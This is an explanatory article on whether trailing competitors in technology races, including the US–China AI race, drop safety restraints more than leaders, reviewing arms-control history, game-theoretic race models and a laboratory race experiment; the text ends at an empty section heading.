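# Do Laggards in a Technology Race Abandon Safety Restraints More Than Leaders?

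## What counts as falling behind and what counts as abandoning restraint

A technology race is a contest between companies or states to be first to build some capability, or to have more of it than a rival. States have raced to build battleships, nuclear missiles and spacecraft, and many people now describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, with American companies ahead and Chinese ones close behind. The leader is the competitor ahead in the relevant capability at a given time, and the laggard is the one behind. Both usually work under restraints, which are limits that an actor accepts, willingly or not, on what it builds, deploys or does. Examples include a cap on the size of warships, a ban on poison gas, and a company's promise to test a model before releasing it.

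People in AI policy often argue that the laggard will drop its restraints first because it has the most to gain from a gamble. If so, widening a careful competitor's lead looks safe, because the careless one stays far from any system powerful enough to do great harm. But if leaders cut corners just as much, a wider lead does not by itself improve safety, and the effort to get it may speed up the whole race.

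### The argument that a lead buys safety

In *2028* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, warns that a neck-and-neck race between American and Chinese laboratories "could make industry and government-led safety and governance efforts more difficult". Companies would rush out new models without proper tests, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic proposes tighter controls on chip exports and on the copying of American models, so that the United States and its allies can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

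This argument is about the size of the gap. When American and Chinese firms are close together, both face pressure to skip tests, and the laggard need not be any worse than the leader. Anthropic also claims that safety practice in Chinese laboratories falls short of American practice, but regulation, money or national politics could explain such a difference as easily as being behind. The writing of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has the same ambiguity. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his prediction that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". (Alignment risks are the dangers of an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend.) Amodei is describing what would happen if China took the lead, so his prediction concerns who the competitor is, whatever its place in the race.

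A lead gives the leader time to be careful, but the leader may not use it that way. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and reply that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States "would regard a safety regime as an important goal". They write that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI and has shown "little concern for whether ASI [artificial superintelligence] would be properly aligned".

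Some leaders in the AI race propose slowing down for the sake of safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can catch up, and expects that a coordinated slowdown could gain a year or two without the United States losing its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country has room to do this because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI and could use part of that advantage for safety and security. Companies and governments might still choose not to, however, and even a careful leader can speed up the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, maintains that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practice, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

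Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. Technology commentator Xiang Ligang raised this objection in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), though the newspaper is Chinese state media and not neutral. Anthropic's interest is a reason to check its argument, but it isn't evidence that the argument is wrong.

If being behind makes a competitor reckless, then widening the lead worsens the condition that makes the rival reckless. The policy of widening the lead can still work if a distant laggard cannot do much damage, but that is a further assumption, and it does not cover everything a laggard might do. Bauschard points out that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window", and cites a warning that Beijing might then move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American AI effort.

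### Four ways of being behind

"Behind" has at least four meanings in these debates, and an actor can be behind in one sense while well ahead in another.

A weaker state has fewer military and industrial resources overall, but it may still lead in a particular technology. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, when its economy was much smaller than the American one.

A competitor is a laggard if it is behind in a particular technology, and strong states are often laggards in something. China is an industrial giant but is far behind in advanced chips. Even within AI, who is behind depends on what is measured. Parrack puts the American lead in research and development at only a few months, compared with the nine-to-one advantage in computing power, while Anthropic credits China with world-class talent and abundant cheap energy. Bauschard lists a dozen things in which a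 country might lead, including robotics, cyber defence and the use of AI in ordinary institutions, and sees no reason why one country should lead in all of them.

A country can be losing a war while leading in a weapons technology. In the autumn of 1944, Germany was retreating on two fronts while firing the V-2, a long-range ballistic missile that none of its enemies could match.

An actor loses ground when its position in the race gets worse, whether it started ahead or behind. The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet test of August 1949. A year later it had lost ground because it no longer had a monopoly, even though it had some three hundred warheads and the Soviet Union had only a handful.

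These conditions give an actor different reasons to drop a restraint. A state close to defeat may think it has nothing left to protect, while one that is merely weak may have much to protect and few friends to help it if others retaliate. A leader whose margin is shrinking may feel more alarm than a laggard that has been comfortably second for decades. Rendall and colleagues note that states afraid of a rival gaining a decisive advantage have started preventive wars in the past. They also suggest that automated decisions to launch nuclear weapons might appeal to "weaker states that are losing ground". This is plausible, but it combines weakness with losing ground, so a case that fits both cannot show which one led the state to drop the restraint.

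The distinction between being behind and losing ground matters for policies meant to widen a lead. Global Times quotes Amodei as hoping that his proposed measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. If they succeeded, China would be losing ground as well as being behind, and evidence about laggards in a stable position would be a poor guide to its behaviour. Formal models of races deal mostly with a gap in a single technology, while the historical evidence from war is largely about weakness and defeat, so applying findings from one to the other requires an argument that connects them.

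### Restraints, and the ways out of them

Restraints come from different sources. Victors may impose them on a defeated state, as the Allies did on Germany at Versailles in 1919. A state that evades such terms may do so out of resentment, which is different from being weak or behind in a technology. Rivals may also agree on a limit, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on missile launchers in 1972. The laws of war bind strong and weak alike, at least on paper, and rest partly on reciprocity, meaning that each side complies because the other does and stops if the other stops. Finally, an actor may set rules for itself. Many safety commitments by AI companies are of this kind, and no treaty partner can object when they change.

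An actor can also escape a restraint in several ways. Violation means breaking it, secretly or openly, while still formally bound. Withdrawal means leaving an agreement openly, usually by its own exit procedure, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A state can refuse to sign, as India has with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; strictly speaking it abandons nothing, but it is just as free of the limit. An actor that made its own rules can rewrite them. Anthropic loosened its safety pledge under competitive pressure, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

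An actor's strength may well affect how it abandons restraint. A powerful state can often withstand the diplomatic backlash from leaving a treaty or staying out of it, while a weaker one may have to sign under pressure and then cheat. Where that happens, counting only violations makes strong states look more restrained than they are, because their departures are lawful. Open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret violation in that it warns rivals, but a comparison of how often laggards and leaders abandon restraint has to include both.

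### Why a list of violators proves little

Many of the best-known violators of arms control rules were weak or defeated states, but a list of violators doesn't show how often such states cheat. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many actors the rule bound, how often each had a chance to gain by breaking it, and how likely a violation was to be detected.

An invented example shows how much the list can mislead. Suppose a rule binds thirty weak states and ten strong ones. The weak states fight more often, so each has twice as many chances to benefit from breaking the rule as a strong state does. They are also worse at hiding what they do.

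| | Weak states | Strong states |
|---|---|---|
| States bound by the rule | 30 | 10 |
| Opportunities per state | 20 | 10 |
| Total opportunities | 600 | 100 |
| Actual violations | 30 | 5 |
| Chance that a violation comes to light | 80% | 40% |
| Known violations | 24 | 2 |
| Actual violations per opportunity | 5% | 5% |

Weak states committed 24 of the 26 known violations, twelve times as many as other states. Per state, the ratio is four to one. Per opportunity, it is two to one, with known violation rates of 4 percent for weak states and 2 percent for the others. After correcting for detection, both groups break the rule on 5 percent of occasions.

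The last correction is the hardest, because nobody can observe the violations that stayed hidden. If the chance of detection had been 80 percent for both groups, the same two known cases would imply that strong states broke the rule half as often as weak ones. The bias can also run the other way. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which the main naval powers signed in 1922, Japan was the laggard and many of its breaches were secret. The United States failed to detect most of them, according to a historian cited in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). Meanwhile, two American aircraft carriers displaced close to 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000. A list drawn up at the time would have understated Japan's violations.

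### What the parties chose to sign

Even a well-measured rate can mislead, because states choose which agreements to join. Downs and colleagues gave the classic account of this selection problem. They were responding to scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states generally keep their treaties even though they rarely face punishment for breaking them. The managerial school concluded that punishment matters little, and that most lapses come from vague wording, lack of administrative capacity or changed circumstances.

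Downs and colleagues replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent and fifteen in a district that has not. The players make about as many mistakes in both, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. Governments choose treaties in much the same way, and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to be broken constantly. High compliance may therefore mean only that the treaties required little.

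The missing quantity is what they call depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent and consider cutting them together. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so deterring cheating takes a longer punishment. In their example, a cut of 5 percent needs the threat of only two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

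Compliance with the arms treaties of the 1970s, for example, is weak evidence of self-restraint because their limits were loose. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. SALT II, signed in 1979, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

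Later treaties fit the theory less well. The strategic arms reduction agreements (START) cut nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent, without strong provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that some deep agreements lack strong enforcement, but doubt that these were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have kept building weapons was collapsing. They may be right, but judging a treaty's depth requires guessing what states would have done without it, and if that guess is loosely constrained, one could explain away any demanding treaty that states kept.

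Comparing leaders and laggards is further complicated because the same agreement can be shallow for one party and deep for another. A freeze at present levels requires little of a leader that has finished building, but it forbids the laggard to catch up. If the laggard then cheats more, the heavier burden may be the cause. Conversely, a poor state that renounces a weapon it could never have afforded will comply fully without giving anything up. The problem is most extreme with self-made rules, because each party decides how much to demand of itself, so an AI company that has never broken a safety commitment may have committed itself to very little.

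Downs and colleagues expect selection to distort the set of violations less than the set of treaties, because the few agreements that tempt states to cheat will be overrepresented among violations. Cases of cheating can therefore help show why states cheat, even where they cannot show how often. In fisheries, where eleven international commissions issued rules with weak enforcement, the principal violators were often developed states. These states could afford to monitor their fleets but saw little reason to hold their own fishermen to rules that other countries were likely to ignore.

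## Why a trailing competitor might take more risk, or less

A competitor that is behind will probably lose if it plays safe, which gives it a reason to gamble. But being behind also makes the gamble less likely to succeed, and a disaster could hurt the laggard as much as anyone else. Economists and political scientists have used game-theoretic models to work out whether the reason to gamble outweighs the reasons not to. Each model specifies the players, their choices and their payoffs. Its solution is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

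### Two states and a half-understood technology

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states racing to deploy a technology that would give the first to succeed a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each period, both states see both levels, and each decides whether to wait or deploy. If neither then wins or causes a disaster, the race continues, and each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A laggard can therefore catch up through luck.

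A state that deploys also chooses a version of the technology. At level 2, it can use the most capable version it knows how to build or a less capable one that it understands better. This choice involves a safety-performance tradeoff, because the more capable version gives the state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster, such as an accidental nuclear war, that would harm both states equally. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger, so both states have some reason to wait.

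The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, where *e* is a number between 0 and 1, and a disaster gives each state −1. Stafford and colleagues call *e* the enmity between the states, because it measures how bad each thinks it would be for the other to win. Since *e* is below 1, the model covers only states that would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The laggard can deploy only the level 1 version, which is at the limit of the laggard's understanding. If it waits until it reaches level 2, it can deploy something just as capable much more safely, but waiting also gives the leader time to win. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the risk of disaster per attempt is 11 percent before the laggard catches up and 1 percent afterwards.

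Stafford and colleagues find that the laggard's choice depends on enmity and on how well its inferior technology works. If enmity is only moderate, or the technology has little chance of succeeding, the laggard holds back. The shared risk is then lower while the gap lasts and rises if the laggard catches up, because two equal states both deploy. A laggard that is both highly hostile and fairly capable deploys at once. In that case the shared risk falls if it catches up, because it can then compete with a version it understands. (When enmity is very low, both states wait for the safe version, and there is no risk either way.)

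They compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are neck and neck are unlikely to cheat if they would probably be caught, and those far behind give up. The runner to worry about is slightly behind and can still win, but only by cutting a corner.

A reckless laggard can also push the leader to take more risk. When both states deploy in the same period, the more capable version gets the first chance to win or to cause a disaster. A leader that expects the laggard to gamble may therefore deploy a riskier version to end the race before the laggard causes a catastrophe. An observer who saw only the leader's behaviour might blame the leader for a danger that the laggard created.

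The result still holds if the model is changed so that a disaster hurts only the state that causes it, the kind of risk people faced in the laboratory race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). It also holds with more than two racers, although two leaders and one laggard can then be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader. If even level 3 is dangerous, a large gap is the most dangerous position when the laggard is hostile and capable, and the safest when it is not.

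In this model, being "far behind" means having technology that rarely works, which is what discourages the laggard. A state with old but effective weapons therefore counts as capable, however long the leader has been ahead. Stafford and colleagues also consider only strategies that depend on current knowledge levels, so a state that has just fallen behind behaves exactly like one that started behind. The model would therefore not capture any recklessness caused by alarm at a worsening position.

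### When a gamble beats conceding

A simpler calculation, not taken from the paper and using invented numbers, shows why enmity and capability matter together. Suppose the laggard chooses once between conceding, which lets the rival win safely, and deploying a dangerous version now. Let winning be worth 1 to the laggard, a rival's victory −*e* and a disaster −*D*. Deploying causes a disaster with probability *d*. If no disaster occurs, the laggard wins with probability *p*, and otherwise the rival wins.

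Conceding is worth −*e*. Gambling is worth (1 − *d*)[*p* − (1 − *p*)*e*] − *dD*. After rearranging, gambling is better when

(1 − *d*)*p*(1 + *e*) > *d*(*D* − *e*).

The left side is the chance of turning defeat into victory, multiplied by how much better victory is than defeat. The right side is the chance of disaster, multiplied by how much worse disaster is than defeat. With *d* = 0.1 and *D* = 10, three laggards would choose as follows.

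| Laggard | *p* | *e* | Left side | Right side | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, mildly hostile | 0.3 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.9 | Concede |
| Capable, very hostile | 0.3 | 5 | 1.62 | 0.5 | Gamble |
| Very weak, very hostile | 0.02 | 5 | 0.108 | 0.5 | Concede |

Enmity affects both sides of the inequality by making victory more valuable relative to defeat and narrowing the difference between defeat and disaster. The laggard needs a better than 50 percent chance of winning before it gambles when enmity is 1, but only a little over 9 percent when enmity is 5.

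The calculation assumes that conceding is safe, but a laggard may not trust the leader to avoid disaster. Suppose the mildly hostile laggard in the table believes that the leader would have a 20 percent chance of causing the same disaster if it won. Conceding is now worth −2.8 and gambling about −2.5, so the laggard gambles. Doubts about a rival's competence can therefore lead a laggard to gamble, just as hostility can.

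They can also make the disaster itself less of a deterrent. If the laggard puts the leader's risk at 30 percent, it gambles even if the disaster is ten times as bad, because conceding does not protect it. David Tan reaches a stronger result in a model of two firms deciding when to deploy a technology that could cause a catastrophe harming both. The shared harm cancels out when each firm compares deploying first with letting its rival do so, and greater harm widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy against their joint interest. Warning a laggard about the danger may therefore do little unless it also believes that the leader will be careful.

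A laggard may do better to wait and learn from the leader than to concede for good. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, shows that firms sometimes delay deployment to learn from a rival's experiments while the rival bears the risk. A trailing firm that can copy what works has less reason to take risks itself.

### When safer technology invites riskier use

Making a technology safer can encourage people to use it in more dangerous ways, an effect known as risk compensation. The capable, mildly hostile laggard in the table concedes when deployment carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. If researchers halve that risk, the left side of the inequality becomes 0.57 and the right side 0.45, so the laggard deploys, and the chance that it causes a disaster rises from zero to 5 percent.

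Stafford and colleagues find the same effect in their full model. In one example, they set enmity at 0.3 and vary the risk a state runs each time it deploys the most capable version it can build. When this risk is above about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys while one is ahead, and both use the safer version if they draw level. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard still waits. Below 17 percent, both states deploy their most capable version whatever their position. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would make the race more dangerous overall.

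Once both states are deploying their most dangerous versions, further safety improvements only reduce the risk. They reach that point sooner when enmity is high. Safety research is therefore more likely to help in a race between bitter rivals, who are already reckless, than in one between moderate rivals, whom the danger still restrains. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a small advance until they can make the technology much safer, or concentrate on making a less powerful version safe. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have hesitated to field for fear of terrible mistakes. Partial safety progress might persuade those powers to deploy the weapons while serious risks remain.

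A safety advance can remove a state's restraint only if the state knows roughly how dangerous its technology is and is holding back for that reason, and it is unclear how often this is true in practice. A state that underestimates the danger, or would deploy anyway, has no restraint to remove.

Lower enmity, by contrast, never increases the risk in this model. Stafford and colleagues therefore caution against using their results to argue for widening or narrowing the gap between great powers. They think building trust between rivals may work better.

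### How a laggard can set the leader's level of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier and simpler model, in which the laggard makes the race dangerous without ever deploying anything, whereas in the model of Stafford and colleagues it can cause a disaster itself. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is again enmity. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

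If every team knows the others' capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second best. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ to overtake it. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the second team gains nothing by cutting safety this far if *s* is at most Δ/*e*.

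The leader chooses exactly this level, or complete safety if the gap is at least *e*. The laggard's options determine how safe the leader can be, because if the leader were any more careful, the laggard would find it worthwhile to cut corners and win. Being less careful would add risk for no benefit.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend this model for two states and also work out what the laggard does. Its safety level is the leader's multiplied by 1 − *e*. With enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these results:

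| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The laggard is less careful than the leader whenever there is a gap, as the common argument in AI policy supposes. But the laggard's carelessness never causes the disaster, because the more capable team always wins. The laggard adds risk only by pressing the leader to cut back on safety, so the race gets safer as the gap widens, until the leader can be completely safe and still win.

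This is strong theoretical support for the claim that a lead improves safety, but it depends on how the leader uses that lead. In the model, a leader sure of winning gains nothing from extra speed and fears the disaster, so it uses its whole lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would do the same. A leader that thought the danger was exaggerated, or wanted to be as far ahead as possible, would use its lead differently.

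Lower enmity has much the same effect as a wider gap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 40 percent. If the winner had promised half its prize to causes that every firm valued as highly as winning, enmity would in effect halve and the leader's safety would rise to 80 percent, with the gap unchanged.

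### Luck, secrecy and learning where a rival stands

A laggard may not know that it is behind, or by how much. Armstrong and colleagues model how such knowledge affects risk. For two teams with the highest possible enmity, 1, and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give an average risk of disaster of zero if neither team knows either capability, even its own, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if both capabilities are public.

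When each team knows only its own capability, less capable teams take more risk. In this example, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 20 percent safety, and one with 1.6 chooses 80 percent. A weak team knows it will probably face a stronger rival, so it gives up more safety to compete. But it wins only if its rival is even weaker, so the danger comes mainly from races in which both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams can be just as dangerous if they are similar in capability.

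In all three cases, though, the more capable team always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption and let luck affect the outcome. How much luck matters depends on decisiveness, their term for how much a small performance advantage improves the chance of winning. For example, a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of victory when decisiveness is 1, and a 98 percent chance when it is 20. Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because a team can then greatly improve its chance of winning by cutting safety a little.

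Learning a rival's position can lower the risk if states find they are far apart and compete less, or raise it if they find they are nearly level and cut safety sharply to get ahead. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' analysis, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead reliably wins. When luck plays a larger part in the race, public knowledge is safer. A policy of openness between AI rivals could therefore help or harm, depending on how close they are and how decisive a small lead is.

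The laggard also sometimes wins by luck, so its own level of safety matters. It matters still more if states test the technology during the race, because a losing state can then cause a disaster too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that each state invests less in safety when the loser's conduct also affects the risk. A cautious state bears the whole loss of speed but controls only part of the danger. If states know nothing about their capabilities and enmity is at its highest, giving the loser as much influence over the risk as the winner can cut safety by half.

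A competitor can be badly wrong about whether it is ahead. In the late 1950s the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would soon have hundreds. The United States rapidly expanded its own programme, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of a state taking risks because it believed it was behind. It does show a leader acting like a laggard, but it is better evidence that fear of being behind speeds up an arms programme than that it makes the programme less safe, because a state can build many missiles without building them carelessly.

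Their account of the first atomic bomb has a similar weakness. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues judged this improbable but stayed uneasy until the first test. Both Emery-Xu and colleagues and Stafford and colleagues connect that test with the race against Germany. The race can explain why the United States started the project and hurried, but not why it went ahead with the test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

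This model is also hard to apply to laggards because Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that a state's capability follows from its existing resources, such as its economy and military spending. The weaker state is therefore always the technological laggard, so the model can't represent a poor country that leads in one technology, as the Soviet Union did in 1957.

### Many firms, or two firms with one hazard

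Two of the models that economists published in 2026 concern the conditions under which everyone races, and do not compare leaders with laggards. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

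Once enough firms are competing, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also affect firms that stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". A laggard that doesn't trust the leader to be safe uses the same reasoning, but Dziuda's argument applies to every firm, whether it leads or trails.

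Extra resources can have opposite effects on safety above and below that number of firms. They always bring AGI closer, but when there are few firms they may also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its development. So removing a trailing firm from the race could reduce the risk even if that firm was no more reckless than the others.

It is less clear how much one firm can achieve by slowing down alone. According to UChicago News, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that rivals slow down only partly in response, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. In Gan's illustrative figures, three racing laboratories complete the last stage of AI development in 18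 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also starts with identical firms. Its two firms advance at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. Further development by either firm risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will want to stop too. If each learns of the other's stop only after a delay, each would rather stop second, and if the delay is very long, both may race until disaster strikes. A firm falls behind only by stopping, and it can't restart, so the model cannot show how a laggard would try to catch up.

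The firms' positions do matter in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Danger arises only when the leading firm has gone beyond what safety knowledge can handle, and a disaster again ends both firms' profits.

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the laggard always develops at full speed until it catches the leader. The leader may pause to let safety knowledge or its rival catch up, after which the two can advance together as fast as safety knowledge grows. The laggard looks much less restrained than the leader, but its racing adds no danger because only the most advanced system creates any. Its speed also helps sustain pacing, since a leader is less willing to wait for a slow rival.

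Whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects the laggard to do after catching up. In one example, a leader with a small advantage does better by slowing if its rival will then keep pace with it. If the rival will race regardless, slowing earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing. The leader therefore races, although slowing would reduce its payoff by only about 1.5 percent.

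The level of danger determines which of these outcomes is possible. When the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because either would gain by racing ahead. In a middle range, both universal racing and pacing are equilibria, so the firms could end up in a race that both would prefer to avoid. When the danger is high, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down at least briefly. Even then, a leader that is already far ahead of safety knowledge may race on, because waiting for safety to catch up would not be worthwhile.

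Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms can develop systems internally for some time before rivals see them, a firm that appears to be keeping pace may be building a lead. In the middle range of danger, pacing may then last only if that period of secrecy is short.

The laggard is harmless in Fudenberg and Koh's model but dangerous in the one Stafford and colleagues describe because the two make different assumptions about safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh assume both firms have the same safety knowledge, so a system that is safe when the leader runs it is equally safe when the laggard does. Stafford and colleagues assume safety depends on what each state has learned for itself, and the laggard has learned less. A trailing AI company would be closer to Fudenberg and Koh's laggard if it could use the leader's safety methods, and closer to the laggard Stafford and colleagues describe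 if it had copied the leader's capabilities without those methods.

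## What people do in laboratory races when they fall behind

The models show what calculating competitors would do, but real people may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to play a company racing a rival for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs. The data only weakly support the argument that laggards drop safety first, although the title suggests strong support.

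### How the race worked

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so players could not plan around a known last round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

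The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

Losers faced no risk, which makes the experiment a poor guide to laggards who could cause a disaster themselves. A player with no hope of winning could choose Unsafe every time and collect an extra 1.4 points per move. Someone certain to win a ten-round race under the 60 percent maximum would gain the same 1.4 points from an Unsafe move, but would add six percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 points. At a maximum of 90 percent, Fernández Domingos and Han point out, a player can even benefit from staying behind on purpose.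 A player who makes one Safe move and then matches an Unsafe rival trails by half a step, collects the extra points and never faces the setback.

The setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so under the 10 percent maximum two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each, slightly more than the 59 they would get by always choosing Safe. Playing Unsafe was therefore a sensible choice for both sides in the low-risk group. Under the 60 percent maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect only 27 points each.

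The design adapts a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which simulated players imitate whichever strategies earn the most. Some always play safe, some never do, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race for a large prize, with the same 1.5-to-1 speed advantage, the group does best if everyone plays safe once the risk of a setback exceeds 33 percent, but unsafe play spreads whenever the risk is below 78 percent. None of these strategies depends on who is ahead, so the experiment could show whether people respond to the score or only to their rival's last move.

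### Copying a rival mattered more than trailing

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a player's general willingness to take risks to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their choice among six coin-flip gambles before the race did not predict how they would play. Danger had some effect, because the share rose to 64 percent in a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, but the researchers added that group only after seeing the first results.

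The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data. These exploratory findings are weaker evidence, because with enough comparisons some will look significant by chance. The strongest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if a rival had just done so (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). An effect this large would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent.

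Position had a weaker and less consistent effect. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead made a player less likely to choose Unsafe next (−0.296, *p* = 0.048). This estimate adjusts for what the player did in the first round. Without that adjustment, the effect was −0.238 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.113).

Players who had just chosen Unsafe responded differently to a lead. For these players, the analysis adds an interaction term of 0.466 (*p* = 0.011) to the basic effect of position, −0.296. The sum is +0.170, so a lead did not make them cautious and may have made them slightly bolder. The table shows the same calculation for every combination of moves, for a player who would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe.

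| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Effect of a one-step lead | Chance of choosing Unsafe next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

Only the effect in the first row has its own significance test. That row also describes a minority of cases, because players chose Safe only 42 percent of the time. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimated a single effect of position for all cases, being ahead slightly increased Unsafe play, by 0.106 or 0.065 depending on the version. Neither estimate was significant at the 5 percent level, but both are in the opposite direction to the one the paper's title implies.

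Players in this game start level and can move faster only by choosing Unsafe, so the player ahead is always the one who has chosen it more often. Race winners had also played Unsafe more than losers. This makes it hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits of the people who get ahead. Adjusting for the first-round choice removes part of the problem, which may be why leaders look more cautious in the adjusted analysis. A cleaner test would give randomly chosen players a head start.

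The data fit the claim that laggards abandon restraint more than leaders only when both sides have been careful so far. In that case, the side that is behind is somewhat more likely to stop being careful first. Once either side has done so, the other tends to follow, and position no longer has a clear effect. Even these patterns are uncertain, because neither a rival's Unsafe move (*p* = 0.057) nor a lead after mutual safety (*p* = 0.064) had a significant effect in the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others.

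### Contests in sport and in the laboratory

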